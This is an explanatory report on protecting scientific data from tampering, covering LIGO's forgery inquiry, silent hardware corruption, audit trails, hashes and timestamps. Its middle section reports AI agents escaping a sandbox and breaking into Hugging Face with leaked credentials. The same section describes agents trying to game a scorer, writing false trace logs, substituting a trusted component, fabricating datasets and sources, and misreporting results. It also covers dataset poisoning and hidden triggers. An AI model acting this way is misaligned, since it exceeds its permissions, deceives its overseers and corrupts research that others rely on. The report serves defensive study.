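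LIGO injected no secret test signals during the first observing run of its upgraded detectors, and Biwer and colleagues reported that it planned none for later runs. It still makes announced injections. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) explains that the public data files mark every second in which a test signal was active. The data from the 2010 secret injection are also public, under the event name *blind_injection*. A copy of the measurements without these labels would appear to contain a discovery.

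### The inquiry into the 2015 detection

On 14 September 2015, four days before LIGO's upgraded detectors were due to begin official observations, they recorded a signal so clean that many scientists who heard about it assumed it was another test. But no team was secretly injecting test signals at the time, and the channels that record such injections were empty. That left the possibility that someone had planted the signal without permission.

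Whitcomb (2016), in *Report of the Detection Committee*, considered three ways someone could have faked the gravitational-wave signal GW150914: replacing the recorded files, adding a signal through the control system, and attaching hardware to the electronics. Replacing the files would have been difficult, though it looks like the simplest method, because the observatories quickly sent their data to several systems. Evans (2015), in *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, notes that two of these systems stored the data and one distributed it, and that checksums were computed soon after recording. A forger would have had to change the copies at both observatories and at Caltech, then erase the traces, including logs stored elsewhere.

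The copies also contained more than 30 versions of the main signal, which LIGO's control system records as it passes the signal through a series of filters to hold the mirrors in position. The filters' settings are known, so an analyst can calculate what each version should look like from the output of the light sensors at the start of the chain. Evans did this for the 2015 signal in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* and found no sign that anything had been added at any point.

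Evans also tried the method on two test signals that imitated the 2015 one. In the first test, staff added the signal partway along the chain, and the later versions clearly differed from the calculation. In the second, they pushed a mirror with a calibration laser, and the versions all agreed because the laser moved the mirror as a wave would. Evidence that the second signal was artificial appeared only in the channel that monitors the laser, so the investigators needed both checks.

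A convincing fake would have had to fit all of these records:

| Record | What investigators found for the 2015 signal |
|---|---|
| Two observatories almost 2,000 miles apart | Matching signals, close enough in time to be one wave |
| Two light sensors at each observatory | The same signal in both, and nothing in the difference between them |
| More than 30 versions in the control system | No difference from the calculated signal large enough to suggest an addition |
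| Test-signal and calibration-laser channels | Only the routine signals |
| Magnetometers, microphones and vibration sensors | No disturbance, though one strong enough to cause the signal would have been obvious |
| Clocks separate from the main timing system | Correct time stamps |
| Software on the control computers | No unexplained differences from archived versions |
| Door logs and inspections | No unauthorised entry and no unexpected devices |

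The inquiry committee could not completely exclude a hidden program that had deleted itself, because the control computers did not yet keep logs that would have shown whether an extra program was running. By the time of another strong signal, on 26 December, LIGO had those logs and had restarted the machines, which made a hidden program less likely.

The other gap was in the hardware, where the commissioning team's report, LIGO (2015), found that one monitor was not sensitive enough to have recorded a false signal of the required size. The best evidence against tampering there came from inspections 8 and 15 days after the event. Someone could have removed a device by then, although the door logs would probably have recorded that person. Evans rated those logs as better at one site than the other.

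Whitcomb concluded that tampering was not impossible but would have required a conspiracy of experts with very different skills. The committee called one version "utterly implausible", partly because it would have involved highly trusted colleagues. That reason is a judgement about possible suspects who belonged to the same collaborations as the committee's members. The technical evidence is stronger because it depends less on anyone's honesty.

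Both gaps were close to the instrument, which fits Evans' observation that security and redundancy increase as the signal moves away from its source. A small laboratory cannot record 30 versions of every measurement, but it can keep the chromatograph's raw signal, pump-pressure log and list of injected samples under separate accounts. Anyone who fabricated a reading would have to make all three records agree.

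### Errors that hardware makes by itself

A file can change without anyone editing it. In 2007 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ran a program that wrote a known pattern to disk on about 3,500 computers and read it back. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) reports about 1,000 mismatches on some 170 machines, in 41 petabytes of traffic. The hardware gave no error message for any of the mismatches.

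CERN then checked real files and found 22 of 33,700 corrupt, or about one in 1,500, according to a blog summary of the results (StorageMojo, 2007). At that rate, an archive of a million files would have about 650 corrupt ones before anyone tampered with it. If this corruption occurred after the files were first hashed, and someone also altered five files, tampering would account for fewer than 1% of the failed fixity checks. Staff might restore every file from a backup without investigating why those five had changed.

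The rate of data corruption varies widely between storage systems. In one disk test at CERN, a fault in the drives' built-in software caused 80% of the errors, and CERN corrected it by updating 3,000 drives. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues studied 1.53 million drives over 41 months. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that cheaper "nearline" disks in that study corrupted data at ten times the rate of enterprise drives. An archive therefore needs to measure its own background rate before it can tell whether a cluster of failures is unusual.

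The form of the damage can also help distinguish an edit from accidental corruption. Kelemen found flipped bits, short stretches of unrelated data, 64-kilobyte blocks of old data and runs of zeros. Most of these would make a table visibly wrong, but one flipped bit in a plain text file can turn "4.2" into a plausible "6.2" or "0.2". Turning it into "2.4" takes four specific flips and no others, so an edit is a much more likely explanation.

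Faulty processors can calculate a wrong number and then store it correctly. The first hash is computed from that wrong number, so later checks against it will pass. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Facebook (now Meta), reports that the company had found hundreds of such processors and that their errors were repeatable. A second run on the same machine may therefore give the same wrong number, so it is better to repeat the calculation on a different machine.

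*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centres can silently produce wrong results. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Known faulty processors gave wrong outputs at a median rate of about one per 1,200 hours of testing. On one widely used platform, tests before the machines entered service found only 12% of the defective ones.

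*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives a similar figure for Meta, about one machine in 1,000. Newer hardware has not ended the problem. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the faults Meta's engineers had to handle when they began training AI models on AMD chips. A laboratory that suspects an agent of changing a result should therefore rerun the agent's code on different hardware before drawing a conclusion.

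### Audit trails in regulated laboratories

Drug makers in the United States have to protect records from the moment of measurement. The federal rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires the computer itself to record changes in an audit trail without hiding earlier values. If someone changed a river reading from 4.2 to 2.4 on such a system, it would keep both values and record the account that made the change.

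Inspectors expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). "Contemporaneous" means staff record a result when they obtain it, and "original" means they keep the first record or a true copy. Together, these two requirements leave less time for an unrecorded change. Accuracy still needs separate evidence, such as calibration checks.

An audit trail exposes tampering only if someone reads it. In 2005 FDA inspectors found that analysts at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had manipulated chromatography data so that failing results appeared to pass. The paper reports looked acceptable. The evidence was in the electronic records, including the software's audit trail, which the company's quality unit had not reviewed.

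An audit trail cannot cover what happens outside the system that keeps it. An analyst can dilute a sample before the instrument measures it, or run it first on another instrument and discard a bad result. Regulators therefore compare the electronic record with sample inventories and instrument logs, much as LIGO's investigators compared their data channels with door records.

### Signing at the instrument

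Mirsky and colleagues recommended that each CT scanner sign its scans. A digital signature combines a hash of the file with a secret key, so anyone can check which device produced the file and whether it has changed since. The standard format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, and some suppliers offered the feature, but the researchers had not seen a hospital network use it.

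When the scanner signs each scan, the first hash is computed at the scanner instead of at the archive. In the experiment, a signature would have exposed both the added and the removed tumours, provided that the radiologist's software checked it. The researchers advised administrators to confirm that the software does so, because a viewer that does not check signatures will display an altered scan as usual.

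A signature does not protect data from changes made before signing. If someone has altered a scanner's software, the scanner will sign the false image. A chromatograph that signs the calculated concentration instead of the raw signal will sign a wrong concentration if its calibration file contains the wrong slope. If the signing key is an ordinary file on the control computer, an administrator can use it to sign anything, so it is safer to store the key in a separate chip that never releases it.

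Legitimate processing, such as converting units or cropping an image, also invalidates a file's signature because it changes the file. Laboratories therefore need to keep the signed original and record how they produced the published version from it. Otherwise readers cannot tell ordinary processing from tampering, and will soon learn to ignore failed signature checks.

### When an agent runs the laboratory

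In an agent-run laboratory, one system may choose the samples, operate the instrument, adjust the calibration and write the final table. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that an attacker could send harmful commands to laboratory robots through such an agent. They also describe a hidden trigger, such as a chemical identifier, that would make a laboratory automation model sabotage an experiment. Their paper is a survey with proposals, so it does not show how often either attack would succeed. They found almost no benchmarks for data poisoning or hidden triggers in scientific work.

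An agent could also make data inaccurate without an attacker. Suppose the check sample reads 4.0 instead of 5.0 because the chromatograph's lamp is failing, and the agent's task is to bring the instrument within tolerance. It could change the calibration slope until the sample reads 5.0. The check would then pass even though the lamp was still failing. If the lamp weakened further, later readings would be too low, but every raw file would still have a valid signature.

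The FDA advises drug makers not to give administrator rights to the people responsible for a record's content. A laboratory could limit an agent's ability to alter data in the same way. The agent's account could request measurements and read the signed raw files, while a separate account controlled the calibration, the signing key and the logs. The agent could propose a new calibration slope, but before the new slope took effect, a person or an independent program would measure a check sample that the agent had not used to set it. Each recalibration would take slightly longer, but routine measurements could continue without a person's approval.

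## What AI agents have already done to scientific data

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models, and gained the ability to change some of them. One intrusion is not enough to estimate how often agents would do this. Rates of fabrication and error come mostly from tests, in which agents have invented missing data, reported numbers that contradict their own files and repeated false conclusions from altered datasets. Researchers designed the test situations, so records of agents in ordinary use are a useful check on those rates.

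### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal software service and then attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

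| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 | Agents get around the sandbox's network controls and reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirms that the accounts have write access and shares the credentials with other agents |
| 11 | Agents upload a malicious dataset and run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers and copy private data |
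| 13 | Agents edit a private code repository, but the edit never reaches the main version |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own models and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, and most of those actions failed (Fortune, 2026). The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison (2026) notes that Hugging Face's team thought a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was speed.

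The agents were trying to pass their test, and OpenAI found they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be looking mainly for how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it, rather than for the answers. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark.

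On either account, altering other people's datasets would not have helped the agents. A Hugging Face employee also told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without executing it. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can get write access to scientific data, but weak evidence about whether they would falsify that data.

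The agents did falsify some records that were keeping them from a passing score. Inside OpenAI's network, one agent stored its own software under the name of a trusted component of CyberGym, another security benchmark. Any program that later requested the trusted component could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no sign that one did. A scientist would face the same problem after downloading a file with the right name but the wrong contents. Comparing the file's hash with one from the original publisher would reveal the substitution.

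Some agents also wrote false entries in their own trace logs, the step-by-step records of what they did. In roughly 7% of the logs that METR examined, the agent had at some point run a different command from the one the log showed, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their logs.

### How Hugging Face checked its public datasets

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets" or hosted applications. The company published the disclosure three days after the attack ended, while it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. Its own AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 logged events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real effects from decoys. The company first tried commercial models for this work, but they refused to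 process the attack code in the logs, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

Hugging Face also verified that its published software packages were clean, but it did not describe how it had checked the datasets. An analysis of logs can easily miss a change made with a user's genuine credentials, because the change is logged as an ordinary edit by that user. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone could have had write access even if no unauthorised package went out.

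OpenAI's later report shows that the agents wrote to public dataset repositories. They used one to pass commands to the servers they controlled. They also split an encrypted copy of a private benchmark into five parts and stored it in a public repository. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement if the agents only added files and didn't change existing data. The owners of the 14 accounts can compare their current files with copies from before 10 July to check more reliably whether their data was changed. They may want to use much older copies, because the credentials were in a public dataset, where anyone could have found them before the agents did.

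*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's own security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. Scientists install packages from such repositories to process their data, so a malicious package could alter results in many laboratories without changing any stored dataset.

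Few laboratories will run agents under these conditions. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, and both companies were testing their models' ability to break into computers. An agent that analyses river samples won't be asked to break into anything, but it may well run into a locked file or a task it cannot finish.

### Data that agents made up

In May 2026, two months before the break-in, an OpenAI agent in training needed a protein database file that its sandbox did not let it reach. It left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, another agent that needed the file searched Hugging Face for it, using a credential that someone had exposed online. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested usually made up the missing data instead.

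The benchmark SciIntegrity-Bench sets 11 kinds of trap, with three tasks for each, in fields from ecology to computational chemistry. Seven models tried every task once, making 231 runs. Human annotators checked each report and trace log against a list of violations that the researchers had written in advance. They marked 36 runs (15.6%) as misconduct. Another 43 were unsound but not misconduct, in some cases because the agent had disclosed the problem.

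Kimi 2.5 Pro committed misconduct in 12 of its 33 runs, GLM 5 Pro in seven, Qwen3.5 in six, Gemini 3.1 Pro in five, DeepSeek V3.2 in three, GPT 5.2 in two and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one. With a single run per task, chance could easily explain the gap between one and three, but not the gap between one and 12. Even Claude, which had the best record, fabricated a whole dataset in its one case, reporting 2,400 rows from the empty sensor file without saying it had made them up.

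The models followed some rules of good practice much better than others. None of them tuned a method on the test data or reported only the metrics that looked good. But when a task required a tool they could not use, annotators found a problem in 95% of runs. In one of these runs, Qwen3.5 had no access key for an online AI service, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message number and usage statistics, and analysed that.

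Some agents also made up where their data came from. Yang and colleagues gave Kimi an incomplete laboratory notebook and asked for a full procedure for making copper nanoparticles. Where the notebook said details were missing, Kimi filled in a solvent and a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and said they came from a literature comparison it had not made. A reader would have to check the notebook to discover this, because a provenance record written by the agent would repeat the false source.

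The benchmark consists of traps, but agents have also fabricated data in real work. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four systems their group had built for climate and environmental research. When a download failed, some agents put random numbers in variables that should have held climate-model output. In another session, every route to an archive led to a paywall, and the agent invented the fields it could not download. Nobody noticed until someone read the final answer.

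A third system received an empty table of climate data and still wrote a fluent answer without warning the user. Early versions of the group's software also made up climatologies (long-term climate averages) and cited real datasets as their source. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from the catalogue, since they recorded incidents as they came across them. The catalogue does show that fabrication after a failed download happens outside benchmarks.

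The group now scans each script before it runs and stops any that uses random numbers in place of data. The scan has already caught agents doing this. The researchers also require tools to return an explicit failure when they cannot reach their source, and they want "unknown" to be an acceptable answer. The scan is probably the most dependable of these measures because it works regardless of a model's tendency to make up data. Yang and colleagues found that models made up data just as often after the pressure to finish was gone.

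Agents can also hide errors that they did not cause. In one of the group's systems, an ordinary programming mistake swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years, so requests for local species returned species from the wrong part of the planet. When a user asked about an inland garden, the list included a deep-sea fish, and the language model generated the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". A plausible explanation like this makes people less likely to notice the error, and several wrong answers had already passed a casual review.

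### Papers that contradict their own files

Agents also misreport data even when they have everything they need. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies that nobody had published and that could be done entirely on a computer. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these studies. They received the original paper with its code and data, ample computing power and no time limit. They also received written rules, including one that every number in the agent's paper had to trace to a log.

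Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. The defects overlapped:

| Defect | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used reserved test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
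| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares against | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Some of these defects start with a small oversight. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, and based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agent runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

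The check was strict, since a single violation failed a paper. Requiring a paper to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions would not change the result much, as 31 papers would pass instead of 21. Newer models did better. GPT-6-Astra passed with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. The other six agents, including three earlier Claude models, passed with none.

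GPT-6-Astra graded the papers, including its own, and AI judges sometimes favour their own output. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If that ratio held for the whole benchmark, about 42 papers would pass and 93 would fail, rather than 114, so most would probably still fail.

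Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed all 540 original judgments, four for each paper. Agents mostly violated the conditions requiring the text to match the code and logs, and almost never those meant to catch outright cheating. This fits the researchers' finding that most unsupported numbers were real results from the wrong experiment. An AI model traced more of the correct numbers than their rule-based checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The judge accepted at least one agent's main results even though most of the numbers in its papers could not be traced.

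Typed-in results were rare here, unlike made-up data in Yang and colleagues' missing-data tasks, probably because Lee and colleagues supplied the data. An agent with an empty file can report a result only by inventing one, while an agent with hundreds of result files can pick the wrong number. A reviewer should therefore suspect invented data after a failed download. After a long and successful run, it makes more sense to check which run produced each number, and the agent's trace log is much more useful for that than the paper.

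### Conclusions from poisoned datasets

An agent can also report its data faithfully and still be wrong if someone altered the data before the agent found it. Gyevnár and colleagues tested this with poisoned datasets on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and birth rates in Europe, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. They say the attack has not yet been observed outside their experiment.

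For each topic, one researcher altered a copy of a real dataset and wrote a description that presented it as reliable. The alterations included changed values, invented rows and, for the self-driving cars, an invented table of distances driven. Each dataset came in two versions that pointed to opposite conclusions, and only one was online at a time. Another researcher separately wrote the questions in three wordings, one short and neutral, one more specific, and one long and critical. Three agents each answered every wording five times for each version, which gives the 450 runs.

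The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of runs. The false result appeared without any caveat in 49.56% of write-ups and with a caveat or partial warning in another 9.78%. False results reached the write-up in 58% of runs when the altered data exaggerated the real finding and in 60% when they contradicted it, which is not a measurable difference. Someone tampering with data to promote a particular conclusion would therefore not need the real data to favour it.

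Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the false result without a caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in 55% and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 31%. The rate also varied by topic, from 36% for self-driving cars to 69% for AI and motivation. The motivation question is new and little studied, so the agents may have had less reason to doubt a surprising result. Gyevnár and colleagues also point out that the questions about self-driving cars included a warning about problems with the data.

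Agents drew false conclusions less often when the question was more critical, in 27% of runs compared with 61% for the short question. However, they flagged the dataset in only 6% and 3% of those runs, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The critical wording mostly led agents to search for other data or choose methods that the poisoned dataset did not suit. This protection is fragile because agents would have been no more suspicious of a poisoned dataset that suited the critical question.

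Agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they blamed poor methods rather than manipulation. In other runs, they gave the poisoned dataset credentials it did not have. One agent described it as preregistered, meaning that its makers had publicly committed to their methods in advance. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper cited it, but the paper had cited the original. Some agents questioned the authentic dataset because the description of the poisoned one criticised it.

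### An audit before the analysis

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials with the short question, 150 for each of three conditions. The first condition had no defence. In the second, a persona instructed the agent to be an honest, critical and statistically rigorous scientist. The third added a provenance audit to the persona. Before using a dataset, the agent had to:

- look for credible papers that cite it,
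- look at its downloads, stars and other signs of use,
- search the numbers for simple anomalies,
- compare it with other datasets on the same topic, and
- consider whether someone had manipulated it.

The agent then combined the five results into a single risk score.

| | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False result reached the write-up, with or without a caveat | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
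| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

With the persona alone, 16.67% of the write-ups still gave the false result with no caveat, compared with none of the 150 write-ups with the audit. Zero out of 150 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and 13 of the audited write-ups included false results with some warning. Even so, the improvement is large, and it came from written instructions that any user can add to an agent.

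The most useful checks were comparing the dataset with others and searching for anomalies, such as impossible values or numbers spread too evenly. In a statistical model of the agents' risk scores, these two had the strongest links to a high-risk rating, with odds ratios of about 648 and 145, compared with about 33 for citing papers and 30 for signs of use. The odds ratios reflect how agents weighed the checks when they used all five together, so they do not show how well any one would work alone.

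Comparison with other datasets is likely to matter most when a poisoned copy adds new data. The authentic Philadelphia records ended in mid-2018, but the poisoned copy continued to the end of 2024 with invented police stops. Comparing the two files row by row would confirm the genuine years, but only another source covering the later years could test the invented stops.

The audit also led agents to reject authentic datasets in three cases, a false-positive rate of 2%. Those datasets contained real anomalies. A poisoned dataset was always available in the experiment, but poisoned datasets may be rare in practice. If one dataset in 100 were poisoned, about 28% of the warnings from an audit with these error rates would be correct. A false alarm usually means that an agent sets aside a good dataset, so many scientists would accept this, as long as they treated a warning as a reason to check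 the data and not as an accusation against whoever published them.

Using several agents would catch more cases. When Gyevnár and colleagues counted a dataset as flagged if any of the three agents flagged it, detection rose by about 19 percentage points with the audit and 41 with the persona alone. The agents agreed little more than chance would predict, so each caught cases the others missed. Combining them this way would presumably also add false alarms.

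These results may overstate how often agents would find the poisoned datasets through an open web search. The datasets were in private repositories, so the agents needed a special search tool to find them, and the researchers told them to use it first. In spot checks without that instruction, the agents still looked for datasets, but this does not show that they would have found the same ones.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the outcomes. A researcher who labelled a tenth of the runs by hand mostly agreed with it, so misclassification is unlikely to explain effects this large. All the datasets were tables on social questions. In fields with more settled knowledge, such as chemistry, agents might be harder to mislead, or they might be easier to mislead because fewer people could recognise a wrong value. Newer Claude and GPT models have since come out and may perform differently.

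The most important limit is that the attackers did not adapt to the audit. The researchers designed the poisoned datasets to be simple and easy to make, and several contained anomalies that a basic check could find. An attacker who knew about the audit could remove those anomalies, perhaps with an AI tool that builds data to pass statistical tests. They could also publish several altered datasets that agreed with each other, which would weaken the comparison that worked best. Stars and downloads are even easier to fake, since most platforms in the study count owners' downloads of their own datasets. An attacker would find it much harder to change a dataset that someone else had independently collected and stored, so the audit will be most reliable on topics where such data exist.

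## Checksums, hash trees and timestamps

Gyevnár and colleagues' audit helps an agent judge an unfamiliar dataset. If the dataset is supposed to be a copy of a known one, the agent can check it faster by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the original repository published. A single altered value makes the hashes differ, but so does a harmless change such as a new file format. How much a match proves depends on the type of hash and on who could have changed the published hash.

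### Why a checksum catches accidents

The simplest checksum adds up the numeric codes of a file's characters. In the reading "4.2", the codes are 52, 46 and 50, which add up to 148. If a disk error turns the 4 into a 6, the total becomes 150 and no longer matches the original checksum. But "2.4" also adds up to 148, so this checksum misses swapped digits.

Storage and network software more often uses a cyclic redundancy check such as CRC-32. CRC-32 treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It catches every error that fits within 32 neighbouring bits, including the swap from 4.2 to 2.4. It misses about one in 4.3 billion cases of more widely scattered random damage. At CERN's error rate, CRC-32 would have about a one in seven million chance of missing at least one corrupt file in an archive of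 a million.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) offers almost no protection against deliberate tampering, because its arithmetic is reversible. Someone who has changed a reading can calculate a few bytes that restore the original checksum and put them in a part of the file that nobody reads.

### Collisions and second preimages

Cryptographers design a cryptographic hash so that nobody can do this calculation. SHA-256, which NIST adopted as a standard in 2002, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to control which ones.

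A hash can fail in two ways. In a collision, an attacker finds any two different files with the same hash. In a second preimage, the attacker finds a different file with the same hash as an existing one. Collisions are much easier to find, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday, while it takes 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. For an ideal hash of *n* bits, finding a collision takes about $2^{n/2}$ attempts and finding a second preimage takes about $2^n$.

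| Hash | Length | Collision | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (1992) | 128 bits | Seconds on a laptop | No practical method known |
| SHA-1 (1995) | 160 bits | First found in 2017, now affordable | No practical method known |
| SHA-256 (2002) | 256 bits | No practical method known | No practical method known |

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files that looked different but had the same SHA-1 hash. The work took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics chip. By 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could choose two different file beginnings and complete them so that both files had the same SHA-1 hash, for about $45,000 in rented computing.

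This gives a dishonest depositor an option that an intruder lacks. The depositor can prepare two versions of the river table with the same MD5 hash, one with 4.2 and one with 2.4, and upload the first. Reviewers download it and note the hash. If the depositor later swaps in the second version, perhaps during the month when Zenodo still allows file changes, the hash still matches. An intruder who wants to replace an honest table already in the archive would need a second preimage, which nobody can produce even for MD5.

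A research agent that creates the file has the same advantage as a depositor, because it controls the contents before anyone computes a hash. It would still have to hide the blocks of apparently random bytes that the usual collision methods insert. These are easy to overlook in an image or a binary file but conspicuous in a plain table.

An archive is safest with a hash that many people have tried to break. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) describes AI agents that looked for flaws in published cryptographic designs. A researcher then judged which findings were valid. Eight designs failed, and in one of them a hash made for a signature scheme gave the same output for two readable messages of equal length. That design had received far less scrutiny than SHA-256, which has survived more than twenty years of public attempts to break it.

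### Building a hash tree

An archive with a million files has a million hashes to protect. In 1979, Ralph Merkle worked out how to combine many hashes into one. In an example with four files, A to D, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end.

1. Hash each file, which gives $h_A$, $h_B$, $h_C$ and $h_D$.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: $h_{AB} = H(h_A \,\|\, h_B)$ and $h_{CD} = H(h_C \,\|\, h_D)$.
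3. Join those two and hash again: $\text{root} = H(h_{AB} \,\|\, h_{CD})$.

Changing any file changes that file's hash, the hash of its pair and the root. To prove that file C belongs to the archive, the archive sends a reader two values, $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. The reader hashes C, joins the result with $h_D$ and hashes again, then joins that with $h_{AB}$ and hashes once more. If the final hash equals the root, C is one of the files the archive hashed. The reader doesn't need to see A, B or D, which is useful when some files hold patients' data.

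Each doubling of the number of files adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For an archive of 1,048,576 files ($2^{20}$), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The full list of hashes would take about 34 million bytes. Real systems also add a marker before hashing, so nobody can pass off a joined pair of hashes as a file.

The tree also speeds up the search for a changed file. After rehashing everything, staff compare the new tree with the old one, starting at the root. They follow the branch that differs and reach the file in 20 steps.

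### When the stored hash can change too

A checksum cannot reveal a change made by someone who can rewrite both the file and its stored hash. An agent can do this without ill intent. BagIt, a packaging format that many libraries use, keeps the list of hashes in the same folder as the data, so if an agent "corrects" 4.2 to 2.4 and reruns the packaging script, the folder will pass every later fixity check. A hash tree does not help by itself, because someone with enough access can recompute the 20 hashes above the altered file and store the new root.

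The remedy is to keep at least one hash where that person cannot change it, such as in a printed paper. Micah Altman and Gary King proposed in 2007 that citations of a dataset should include a short fingerprint of its contents, and Dataverse still computes such fingerprints for tables and puts them in the citation. To alter a table unnoticed, someone would also have to alter the papers that cite it. The fingerprint depends on the values and not on the file format, so it stays the same when a table is converted from a statistics package's format to plain text. Numbers are rounded to seven significant digits by default, so a change in the eighth digit would not affect the fingerprint, but a change from 4.2 to 2.4 would.

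### Timestamps

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, of the telephone research company Bellcore, addressed a harder version of the problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to establish when a record existed even if the timekeeper was dishonest. Their model was the laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in, numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later.

In their scheme, a client sends the service only a hash, so the document stays private. The service returns a signed certificate containing the time, a serial number and a hash that links it to the certificate before it. The client also learns who received the next certificate. To backdate a record, the service would have to insert it between two certificates that other clients already hold. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of false certificates so long that a suspicious reader gives up following it.

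Haber and Stornetta, with Dave Bayer, soon added hash trees, so that one published root could cover many documents. Surety, the company that grew out of this work, began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* in 1995. Anyone who wanted to change an old record undetected would then have had to change the copies of the newspaper in every library that kept them.

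Most timestamping services today use a simpler protocol, RFC 3161 (2001). The client sends a hash, and an authority returns the hash and the time under its digital signature. This is quick and uses few resources, but users must trust the authority, a requirement Haber and Stornetta had tried to remove, because a dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, can sign any date.

None of these methods prevents a depositor from timestamping ten versions of a table and later showing only the most convenient one, which would still have a genuine timestamp. A laboratory can counter this by automatically timestamping every raw file under a sequential number, so that a missing file leaves a visible gap.

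### Public logs

In 2011 intruders issued false security certificates for Google and other websites through a Dutch company, DigiNotar, and Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. Certificate issuers now enter website certificates in public logs, where all entries are visible. Each log is a growing hash tree, and its operator regularly signs the current root. A reader can request a proof that an entry is in the tree, like the 640-byte proof above, and a proof that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

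The second proof makes quiet deletion risky, because anyone who kept an old root can expose it. An operator could still show different trees to different readers, so outside monitors collect and compare roots. A log that nobody monitors provides little more protection than an ordinary database.

Sigstore, a free service that started in 2021, uses the same kind of log for software. Developers sign a program's hash, and the log records it. The log accepts a signed hash of any file, so a laboratory could record hashes of its datasets there too. Such a log could have exposed the substituted component in the OpenAI incident if the programs requesting the component had checked the log.

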